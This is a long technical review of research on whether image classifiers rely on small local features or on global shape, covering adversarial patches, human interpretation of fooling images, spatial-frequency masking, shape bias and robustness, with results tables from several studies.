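Patches optimised pixel by pixel are usually hard to interpret. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for changes that a person could describe and then reproduce with ordinary photographs. Their method has three steps:

1. An image generator produces a patch covering a sixteenth of the image, and a program adjusts the generator's internal values until the patch raises the probability of a chosen wrong class. The patch has to work on many source images and in many positions, so it can't exploit the details of a single photograph.
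2. A person looks at several of these patches for something they have in common. Patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies, for example, contained coloured circles.
3. The person pastes a natural image with the same property into new photographs and checks whether the label changes.

In the bee example, the researchers pasted a traffic light into the photograph. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the change and "fly" a probability of 97% after it. A traffic light has no insect parts, so the network must have learned to associate the light's colours or round shapes with flies, at least in pictures that also contain parts of a bee.

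This is evidence that a visible fragment can determine a classifier's answer, and it isn't open to the objection that the effect comes from hidden noise in an optimised patch. But it doesn't show how common such failures are. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural images for this attack and published the six bee photographs, out of 50, in which the target class gained most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

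They also found that patches designed to turn bees into flies differed from patches designed to turn traffic lights into flies. A network that only added up separate local scores would also need different patches, because one patch has to outweigh the evidence for "bee" and the other the evidence for "traffic light". The difference therefore doesn't show that the network combines the patch with its surroundings into a larger feature.

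For comparison, the researchers also pasted in small natural pictures of the target class. These raised the class's average probability to only 0.24%, much less than the optimised patches did. A small but complete object in the corner of a picture apparently affects the network's output much less than a pattern tuned to the network's features.

### Do people see what the networks see?

If networks used only patterns that people can't see, people should be unable to guess a network's answer to an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with five sets of images from four earlier studies. Some were "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as an object, and others were real pictures with a perturbation. Each experiment used a separate group of about 200 people, and in most experiments they had to guess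 which label the network had chosen.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed:

| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
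| Same patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 images like television static, matched to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 perturbed handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs with a patch in the corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 textured 3D objects | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would count as agreeing if they all guessed at random. So 88% is clearly better than guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more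 of the images. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

Among the patterns that people could match to the network's labels, one looked like a chain-link fence, one contained rows of rectangles like the keys of a keyboard, and one had red cross-hatching like the stitching on a baseball. A repeated local pattern was enough for the network to give each image its label with great confidence, even though the baseball image, for instance, shows no ball. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like a baseball and appearing to be one, whereas a network can only pick the best label from its list. On this account, the network and the person may both detect the stitching but differ in what else is needed for them to label the image a baseball.

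Dujmović and colleagues think that people were mostly making educated guesses from simple properties such as colour. Their first experiment used ten of the patterns and gave people four labels to choose from, so chance agreement with the network was 25%. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels fitted the pattern's visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the options for one pattern with a glowing orange curve were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network, which chose from 1,000 labels, was more than 99% confident in "volcano".

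Their other experiments used different kinds of images. In one, they used five patterns that earlier researchers had generated for each category. People agreed with the network well above chance on the pattern most like the category and below chance on the one least like it, although the network was equally confident in both. The researchers also made new static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. People matched these to labels no better than chance, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single image. Finally, the researchers chose 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Pairs of networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network did so only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were plausible.

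The corner patches are Zhou and Firestone's strongest evidence and the most relevant to small features. They changed only about 2% of the pixels, and people preferred the network's label to a random one for all 22. Their creators had noted that some look like miniature versions of the target class. But nobody repeated this test with plausible wrong labels, a change that had removed most of the agreement between people and the network for the abstract patterns.

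Neither side expects people to interpret the faint perturbations of a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone argue that this inability might reflect only the limits of the eye, not a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both readable and unreadable patterns, and that some attacks use changes anyone can see, such as a new colour or pose. Faint perturbations can still affect people slightly. When Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people perturbed photographs for about 70 milliseconds, accuracy fell by less than 10%, though Zhou and Firestone note that the attack included models of the human retina. People may therefore be somewhat sensitive to the same features but give them much less weight.

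### Adding noise to one band of frequencies

Critical-band masking applies the same test to people and networks. If a classifier needs a certain band of spatial frequencies, noise in that band should make it fail, while equally strong noise elsewhere should do little harm. In 2023, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used it on 14 people and 76 networks:

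1. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%, to leave room for the noise.
2. To each picture they added noise from one of seven bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 or 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, which means that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The noise had one of four strengths, and some pictures had none.
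3. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. People had as much time as they wanted.
4. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. The less noise it took, the more sensitive the observer was to that band.

They then fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities, with frequency measured in octaves. If σ is the standard deviation of the curve, its width at half its height is

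bandwidth = 2σ · √(ln 4)

The human bandwidth was 1.00 octave, similar to what earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a ViT to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so people were sensitive to a 2-fold range of frequencies, the ViT to about a 5-fold range, and the ResNet-50 to about a 63-fold range. Noise that is too fine or too coarse to interfere with human recognition can therefore make a network fail.

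The exact widths are less certain than this difference. The noise bands were an octave wide, so the test could hardly have detected a human band much narrower than that. It also used only seven bands and four noise strengths, so quite different networks can have the same fitted curve.

People were most sensitive at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel picture, each of these cycles is 4 to 8 pixels long, so people depended most on fairly fine detail. This is consistent with their use of global shape, because thin lines can trace a whole outline, as in a pencil sketch.

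### Shape bias and blur

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation between the 76 networks. Adding the centre of the band and the peak sensitivity raised this to 51%.

A simpler experiment suggests that the available frequencies affect shape bias directly. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images and left the networks unchanged. For a large CLIP model, a ViT trained on images paired with text, shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as for people. Its error consistency with people (κ) also rose, from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. Accuracy across 17 sets of altered images fell from 78% to 72%, which was also the human average.

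The model had no further training, so it must already have been able to use the coarser shape cues. The blur mainly removed competing evidence from fine texture. A network with a low shape bias on sharp images may therefore still have features for shape. Measuring a high shape bias on blurred images doesn't show which features the network would use on sharp ones.

The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which leaves about 62% of the contrast at 14 cycles per image, 15% at 28 and almost none at 56. This is surprisingly strong, because it removes most of the band to which people were most sensitive in the masking experiment. One likely reason is that Wolff and colleagues compared the model with people who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, when human vision is less sensitive to fine detail, whereas people in the masking experiment had no time limit. Also, Subramanian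 and colleagues note that removing frequencies and masking them with noise give different results even in people.

### Does the frequency band explain robustness?

Subramanian and colleagues found that as adversarial training became stronger, networks resisted attacks better and their bands became wider. This counts against their suggestion that narrowing the band might make networks more robust. One might expect a narrow, human-like band to help because many perturbations contain mostly high frequencies.

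The three properties of the band explained 66% of the variation in robustness among these networks, but there were at most ten networks, all ResNet-50s trained in almost the same way. With ten networks, three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation by chance.

The widening could partly be an artefact of the low contrast. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise, so they start closer to the 50% threshold, and noise in almost any band can push them below it. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore measured accuracy relative to each network's accuracy on the low-contrast images, and used all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 classes. The bands were still wider after adversarial training, at 7.5 octaves for the strongest version in the earlier table and 5.7 for the standard ResNet-50. These values are rough because the noise covered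 only about seven octaves, and any wider value is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

A ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure had a much narrower band, 3.9 octaves, and was more accurate on ordinary images. It classified 40% of attacked images correctly, which was better than the standard network but well below the best adversarially trained network, at 66%. Across all 48 networks, no single measure of frequency use or shape bias predicted performance on every kind of test.

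Correlations like these can't show whether frequency use makes a network robust. Shao and colleagues tested this directly in May 2026, starting with networks trained on brain data. Each network learned to label images and to make its late internal responses resemble the brain activity of people viewing the same images. That activity came from one of seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. Training on activity from later regions made the networks more robust, but training on random signals or brain responses to the wrong images did not.

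To find out which frequencies these networks relied on, the researchers measured how the power of their adversarial perturbations was divided among octaves. Networks whose perturbations had more power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the human band, were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across ten networks. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the highest octave, from 56 to 112 cycles.

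They then trained new networks to favour particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the component waves outside a chosen band. This destroyed the edges and shapes those waves would form, so only the chosen band still contained useful structure.

| Band left intact in these images | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles per image (human band) | Lower, and lower still with 50% of images |
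| Low frequencies (three versions) | Unchanged or slightly higher |
| Either the human band or frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower |

The perturbations of the new networks contained more power in the favoured bands, so the training worked as intended. Unnatural training images can't easily explain the loss of robustness, since the same kind of scrambling did no harm when it spared the low frequencies. Greater reliance on the human band therefore doesn't seem to have made the brain-guided networks robust. Low frequencies may have helped a little, but the networks trained to favour them shifted much further towards them than the brain-guided networks did and gained much less robustness.

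When the researchers instead scrambled only the human band, robustness fell, but less than when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. So the human band is useful to these networks but not especially important for resisting attacks.

The study doesn't fully settle whether the suggestion by Subramanian and colleagues is right. It measured reliance by the power of perturbations rather than by masking, so a network trained to favour the human band might still be sensitive to noise across several octaves. Nobody has yet shown what would happen to a network with a masking band as narrow as people's.

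Shao and colleagues also found that the internal responses of most networks trained on scrambled images were hardly more similar to brain activity than those of ordinary networks. In the two earlier brain regions tested, all of the networks trained this way were far less similar to brain activity than the brain-guided networks were. The researchers suggest that training on scrambled images changed which frequencies a network used, but not which patterns it extracted from them. Different patterns can fall within the same octave, such as the contour of a dog's muzzle and the hairs of its coat.

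## What leads a classifier to use larger features?

Two vision transformers of the same design can differ greatly on the visual anagrams, so architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network uses configuration. The difference could come from the training images, their order or the training objective. Architecture may also matter when the designs differ. New models usually change several of these at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

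### Does training stop at the simplest useful feature?

According to the simplicity hypothesis, often called shortcut learning, a network learns the easiest feature that predicts the label and then has little reason to learn another. The usual training loss makes this plausible. If p is the probability of the correct class and s is that class's score, the loss for one photograph is −log p, and its slope is

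∂(−log p)/∂s = −(1 − p)

The larger this slope, the more the photograph changes the weights. The slope's size is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a network confidently recognises most dogs by their fur, further photographs of dogs teach it little about their outline.

The rival hypothesis is that current architectures lack something they need to use shape. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, tested both ideas on very simple pictures. In one dataset, the first class contained wide rectangles in red or blue, and the second contained tall rectangles in green or magenta, so either shape or colour could distinguish them. Other datasets used stripes instead of colours, or the letters L and T instead of rectangles. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers all learned the colour or the stripes. On plain grey shapes, their accuracy was about 50%,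 the level of chance. When the researchers swapped the colours or stripes of the two classes, the networks classified the pictures by colour or stripes, not shape, almost every time.

The researchers then trained new networks on grey shapes alone. VGG-19 reached 98% on rectangles and 84% on letters, so its preference for colour can't come from an inability to learn these shapes. ResNet-50 reached 76% on rectangles but failed to learn the letters. The transformers learned both tasks after training on ImageNet, but neither from scratch. That failure may be due to a weakness of the architecture, or the pictures may be too artificial for a transformer to learn from.

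The simplicity hypothesis does not explain why colour is simpler than shape for a network. Jarvers and Neumann propose that the difference arises because training averages the weight changes from many images. All red rectangles change a red-sensitive filter in the same direction, so their changes add up. Nearly every rectangle activates a filter for vertical edges, but the direction of each change depends on the rectangle's colour and the background, so many changes cancel.

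They supported this by comparing the weight changes that different images produced in a small CNN. In networks trained on colour or stripes, images with similar weight changes often belonged to the same class, but in networks trained on shape they rarely did. The weight changes overlapped less in a modified CNN, in which neighbouring positions compete so that fewer units respond to each image. After training on coloured rectangles, this network classified 86.5% of grey ones correctly. But telling a wide rectangle from a tall one doesn't require information about how parts are arranged, and a single junction of two lines is enough to tell an L from a T.

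### Clues that people overlook

A feature that is simple for a network may be hard for a person. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and a ResNet-50 to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments, which formed an overall shape. Both the shape and a second clue indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the second clue was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

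People learned the shape and ignored the first three of these clues. When the test figures had only the non-shape clue, people were right 20 to 24% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. They did no better when that clue was present in all the training figures and the shape in only 80%. The network relied more on the non-shape clue than on shape from the start, and used it almost exclusively when it was the better predictor. Thirteen of 25 people did use the colour of the whole figure, and 18 of 25 did when it was more predictive than shape.

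Competition from shape can't fully explain what people missed. In another experiment, the figures had no consistent shape at all:

| Only clue to the category | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four clues. People still failed on the last two even when the researchers told them what to look for, showed each figure for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that these two clues demand too much of human memory, because a person has to remember several colours or places and the category each one belongs to. So people's preference for large features may partly reflect a memory limit that networks don't have.

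The researchers also tried a ResNet-50 that was first trained on stylised photographs, which give networks a high shape bias. It used shape more than before when both clues were equally good, but switched to the local clue when that was more predictive. It switched even when only the last of its 50 layers could change, so the stylised training must have left information about the local clue in the frozen layers.

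### Changing the training images

Stylised training gives each photograph a surface texture unrelated to its class, so texture no longer helps identify the class. If networks learn the simplest useful feature, they would probably then rely on local contours, and not necessarily on the whole object. Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out test is consistent with this, since the stylised network was worse than an ordinary one at detecting a wrong layout.

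Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried less artificial changes. Standard training cuts out a random rectangle covering 8 to 100% of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may show only its flank, which makes the outline an unreliable clue. Training on central crops instead of random ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in the three other CNNs they tested, but ImageNet accuracy fell in all four.

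They then returned to random crops and made further changes, adding each one to those before it:

| Change to the training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
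| Colours, blur and noise changed more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Training images have a large effect on shape bias. However, most of the improvement on sketches came from distorting the colours. The later changes more than doubled shape bias but improved sketch recognition by only about two points, so a network can come to prefer shape in conflict images without getting much better at recognising sketches.

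Hermann and colleagues also found that ordinary networks contain plenty of shape information. A simple classifier that used only the last convolutional layer of AlexNet identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. Shape became harder to identify from later layers, so part of AlexNet's preference for texture seems to arise near its output.

### Changing the architecture

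Architecture had a smaller effect in the same study. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention to nearby positions barely changed its shape bias, from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates, had a shape bias of 20.3%.

Widening the region over which a network combines information seems a more direct approach. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. Max-pooling keeps only the largest response in a small window, such as 3 by 3 positions. Dilation spaces those nine positions out to span 5 by 5. The researchers dilated the max-pooling in a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, froze all its filters and trained only the last layer on six small datasets. They compared it with an existing network whose 3-by-3 filters had been spaced even further apart during its ImageNet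 training.

| Accuracy | Standard | Dilated max-pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues conclude that dilated pooling induces shape bias with little computation, and that it should help on datasets where shape matters more than texture. The evidence is weak. Accuracy rose on only two datasets, and the gain on silhouettes was about seven of 1,400 images. A standard ResNeXt-50 has just one max-pooling layer, close to the input, so dilating it widens the receptive field by only 4 pixels out of several hundred. Accuracy on dog breeds may have fallen sharply simply because the frozen filters no longer receive the fine detail they learned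 to use.

The network with dilated filters is better evidence that spacing can help with shapes, since it improved on sketches, silhouettes and anime faces. However, it lost 26.5 points on dog breeds. Ordinary ImageNet training might therefore not favour such a design, because many of the breeds in ImageNet have similar outlines.

### Training that imitates the development of sight

Babies see the world blurred, in low contrast and with little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether networks benefit from a similar start. They compiled measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 and used them to alter the training images. In the main version, each pass through the training set stood for two months of life. The program altered three properties:

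1. **Acuity.** It blurred each picture with a standard deviation of σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x), where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is visual acuity. In a 224-pixel picture, σ is about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for normal 20/20 vision.
2. **Contrast sensitivity.** It split the picture into its component waves and deleted every wave whose power was below T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1). P_max is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls.
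3. **Colour.** It mixed the colour picture with a grey version, in the proportions S and 1 − S, where S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The researchers trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the developmental training raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. The main version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the strongest raised shape bias to 0.90, close to the human level. Shape bias also rose in eight other architectures, including CNNs and ViTs.

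To test whether the order of the images mattered, the researchers shuffled the stages, so that the network received the same levels of blur, contrast and colour at random times. Shape bias was then markedly lower for most of the training. In the chronological version, shape bias was already high after about 20 simulated months and stayed high as the pictures became sharper. This is good evidence that an early period of poor vision does more than ordinary random changes to the images.

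Contrast sensitivity mattered most. With a smaller dataset, it alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while acuity alone raised it to 0.41 and all three factors together raised it to 0.85. Earlier work had mostly focused on blur. Contrast sensitivity and blur are not fully separate, though, because the strongest waves in a photograph are usually coarse, so deleting the weak ones also removes much of the fine texture.

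Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, in which the elements of a natural scene form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of images, one trained on stylised photographs in 14.3%, and the strongest developmental version in 36.2%. The best large vision-language model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 21.2%. This is better evidence for large features than shape bias is, because no small piece of a scene shows the hidden shape. But such shapes tend to stand out when a person squints, so training on blurred pictures may be especially useful for this test. A test with rearranged parts would show whether the networks use the layout or just coarser detail.

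The training also made networks more robust. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, the main version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network, and it was three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor, for example after heavy compression. Against the strongest projected gradient descent attack tested, the training raised accuracy from 11% to 39%. Adversarially trained networks did well against this kind of attack, but they were only about half as accurate as the developmental network on images with severe impulse noise, which replaces random pixels. It isn't clear that larger features caused these gains, since training on blurred and low-contrast images also makes a network less dependent on details that noise destroys.

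### Tasks that make the arrangement useful

A network should learn to use the arrangement of features if its task rewards this. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) tested this in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, using patterns of four handwritten letters in a 100-pixel image. In one task, the categories differed only in their letters, and in another, only in the positions of the same four letters. The researchers trained seven CNNs on up to 20 categories. In the test, the networks were given one example of each of four new categories and had to match a rotated or shrunken pattern to the right example.

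The networks learned to classify images well both by the letters in them and by the letters' positions. Those trained on positions did almost as well when all the letters were unfamiliar, so they had learned the positions independently of the particular letters. When both letters and positions indicated the category during training, the networks relied more on the positions. In a ResNet-50, the early layers responded mostly to the letters and the later layers mostly to their positions.

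Both this result and that of Malhotra and colleagues are consistent with networks using whichever clue is most dependable, although the two results look like opposites. Each letter came in 500 handwritten versions, but its position was fixed. When Jang and colleagues varied the positions a little, the networks relied on position slightly less.

Networks trained to recognise people from rotated and resized photographs showed the same preference on artificial faces. They matched faces that differed in the spacing of their features better than faces that differed in the features themselves. Networks trained on ImageNet had no such preference. When the training faces were all upright and full-size, the preference remained for shrunken faces but disappeared for rotated ones. So the network needs to be trained to recognise faces under varied conditions. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are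 sensitive to face configuration*, two face-trained networks with quite different designs detected changes to both the features and their arrangement, which also suggests that the task matters more than the exact architecture.

Architecture had some influence on the letter patterns. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet relied more on positions than a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining did. Recurrent connections made no clear difference.

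### Better objectives or more data?

The models with the highest scores on the visual anagrams learned either without labels or from images paired with text. Both objectives might plausibly favour configuration. A caption such as "a dog jumping over a fence" describes several objects and how they relate, so a network that matches pictures to captions can benefit from using more than the fur. Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, often requires a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same photograph. If one version shows a dog's head and the other its hind legs, the network may learn that these parts belong together. But the fur is visible in both versions, so this objective could also reward texture.

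Hermann and colleagues compared several objectives using the same ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50:

| Training objective | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Category labels | 21.9% |
| Telling how far a picture has been rotated | 32.3% |
| SimCLR (matching altered versions of a photograph) | 37.0% |
| Category labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% |

A network trained with SimCLR seems far better than one trained with labels, but not when the labelled network is trained with the same colour distortion, blur and crops. SimCLR's advantage therefore comes from these alterations rather than its objective. Training a network to predict rotation may favour shape because a texture such as gravel looks much the same whichever way up it is. These figures don't measure configuration, and the comparison doesn't include training with text.

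In July 2026, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, tried to separate the objective from the amount of data by comparing many existing networks with people. They used three tasks:

- **Quadrilaterals.** People had searched for the odd one out among figures such as squares, rhombuses and irregular shapes. The best networks' judgments of which figures were similar had a correlation of almost 0.9 with people's, compared with 0.68 for a model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides. The highest correlation the human data allowed was 0.99.
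- **Line figures.** People had picked a figure they had just seen from six choices. The best network's estimates of how hard each trial was had a correlation of 0.54 with people's response times. Adding the length of the shortest program that could draw the figure raised this to 0.71, out of a possible 0.90, so the network had missed some of the structure that people use.
- **Drawings made of simple shapes.** For each photograph, a network ranked 24 drawings by similarity, for instance a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. The correct drawing came 2.2nd on average for the best network. The researchers assume that people would always rank it first.

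On the first two tasks, training-set size predicted the networks' results far better than anything else. With the quadrilaterals, shuffling the training-set sizes among the networks cut 84 percentage points from the share of variation that the regression explained, compared with 5 for the training objective and 3 for the number of adjustable weights. Architecture made a modest difference, which disappeared when the only CNNs compared were ConvNeXt models. On the drawings, the training objective mattered most (78 points, compared with 14 for training-set size), and the DINO family of self-supervised networks did best.

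These regressions can't fully separate the causes, because the label-trained networks also tended to have the smallest training sets (a correlation of −0.69), and larger sets are usually more varied. The results are still evidence that the training objective alone doesn't explain human-like shape perception, though the objective may have its own effect on the drawings, which differ most from photographs. The best test would be to train one architecture on the same images with labels, with captions and without either, and then compare the three versions on the anagrams.

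### Are better models more human?

More accurate models don't always make more human-like errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared 45 models with people on several tests of perceptual grouping, the process by which people see separate elements as a whole. In one test, the models sorted 80 black silhouettes into 16 categories. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten people in the comparison, but only four matched the error consistency (κ) between two people. All four were closed models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

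| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.2% | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |

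The three Claude models show that a newer version isn't necessarily more human-like, although 80 images are too few to conclude much from small differences. The relatively good results of the older networks also need careful interpretation because of how they were obtained. Athreya and Malladi used a separate set of silhouettes to find each network's typical response to each category, then assigned each test image to the category with the closest response. This shows that a ResNet-50 contains information that distinguishes silhouettes, but not that it would use this information when labelling a photograph.

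A model's result on one task was a poor guide to its results on the others. DINOv2 was the best of the image-only and image-text networks at judging which of three colours differed most, but only average at choosing the odd one out of three photographed objects. CLIP and GPT-5.5 were the best of their respective groups at the object task, but they agreed with people's usual choice only 50% and 56% of the time, while people's own choices were 86% consistent.

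Athreya and Malladi treat silhouettes as a test of global shape. But one distinctive part can be enough to identify a silhouette, so a model could make the same mistakes as people without combining the parts into a whole.

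## Does feature scale affect how reliable a classifier is?

People who use a classifier mostly care whether its answers are right, not whether it reaches them as people do. Relying on small features could lead to wrong answers in three ways. A classifier that only counts fragments may accept an impossible object, such as a dog with its legs on its back. It may fail to recognise a familiar object with a new surface, such as a glass dog. One misleading region, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, may also outweigh the rest of the picture.

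### Measured failures and inferred ones

CNNs accept impossible objects in experiments such as those with Frankenstein silhouettes. But dogs with misplaced legs rarely appear in photographs, so this mistake rarely matters by itself. The practical worry is that a classifier might not correctly group the fragments in a crowded scene into objects.

In the York University announcement, Elder warns that vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians on a busy street partly hide one another, so a safety system that perceives only the separate visible fragments could misjudge the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. The warning is an inference, because the study behind the announcement tested animal silhouettes, not traffic scenes. It is plausible for a network that averages local scores over a whole scene. However, a traffic system also has to locate each vehicle and person, and learning to do this may force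 it to group fragments. Elder also suspects that networks need to learn a broader range of tasks than labelling objects before they can match people.

Classifiers' failures on unfamiliar surfaces, such as those of glass figurines and sketches, are well documented. The cause is less certain, because sketches also lack colour and shading and are rare in the training data.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, causing it to misclassify 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The network's local scores favoured a wrong class at 59.9% of positions before the attack and 84.4% afterwards. The patch changed only about a quarter of these local predictions, but it produced extremely high scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

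This last failure also affects classifiers that use larger features. ResNet-50's receptive fields are so wide that the patch can influence the scores at most positions. With smaller fields, it would affect fewer of them. Even without an attack, moving a crop by one pixel can change a classifier's answer.

### Does using shape make a classifier more robust?

A classifier is robust if it stays accurate when the images change, for example through noise, fog or an unfamiliar style. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that a higher shape bias makes networks more robust. They found that including stylised photographs in the training of ResNet-50s improved accuracy under many distortions that the training images did not contain. They trained their best-known version on stylised and ordinary photographs together, then on ordinary ones alone. It reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, so the extra robustness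 did not have to lower accuracy on ordinary images.

But stylised training both makes texture less useful and shows the network a much greater variety of pictures. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, starting with one kind of altered image and then adding ordinary photographs. Some networks started with edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's contours with no surface texture. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

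The researchers then tested them on 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, and on 100 images with conflicting shape and texture. The shape bias column follows from their counts:

| Images used at the start of training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
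| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, with stylised photographs added later | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs, but it was less robust than the ordinary network. The most robust network was trained on blended pictures that still contained natural texture. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from varied styles and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

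The paper ranks networks' shape bias by how many shape answers they give and how badly they do on shuffled pictures. By the usual ratio, the stylised network has the highest shape bias, so whether it ranks above the edge-map network depends on the measure. The conclusion still holds, because the most robust network ranks second from the bottom on both the ratio and the number of shape answers.

Another experiment suggests that ordinary networks already contain robust features. Mummadi and colleagues kept a trained network's filters fixed and used blurred images to adjust only the numbers that scale and shift its feature maps. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%, which shows that the filters could already detect what survives a blur. This isn't a practical defence, because the adjustment used the same distortion as the test.

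Comparisons between existing models are harder to interpret because differences in architecture can affect both shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem, since their 48 ResNet-50s differed only in training. They found quite different relations for different tests:

- On ordinary test images, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose.
- On sketches, cartoons and stylised pictures, networks with a higher shape bias did moderately better, if one leaves out adversarially trained networks.
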